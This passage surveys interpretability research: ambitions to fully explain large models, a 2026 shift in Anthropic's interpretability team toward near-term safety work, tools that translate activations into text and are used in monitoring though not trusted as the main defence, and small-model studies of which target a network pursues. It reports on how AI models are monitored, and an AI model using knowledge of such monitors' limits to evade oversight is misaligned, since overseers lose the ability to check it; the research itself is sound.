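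Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and extends it to language models with up to trillions of parameters. Other researchers have become less ambitious about explaining large models completely. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand all of a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

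Small models are more attractive to study because researchers can come much closer to fully explaining a Sokoban network than a language model. But the results are harder to transfer, because checking whether a large model works in the same way requires some of the understanding of large models that researchers lack. Researchers can still test narrower claims, such as whether editing one representation changes which target a model pursues, without explaining the rest of the network.
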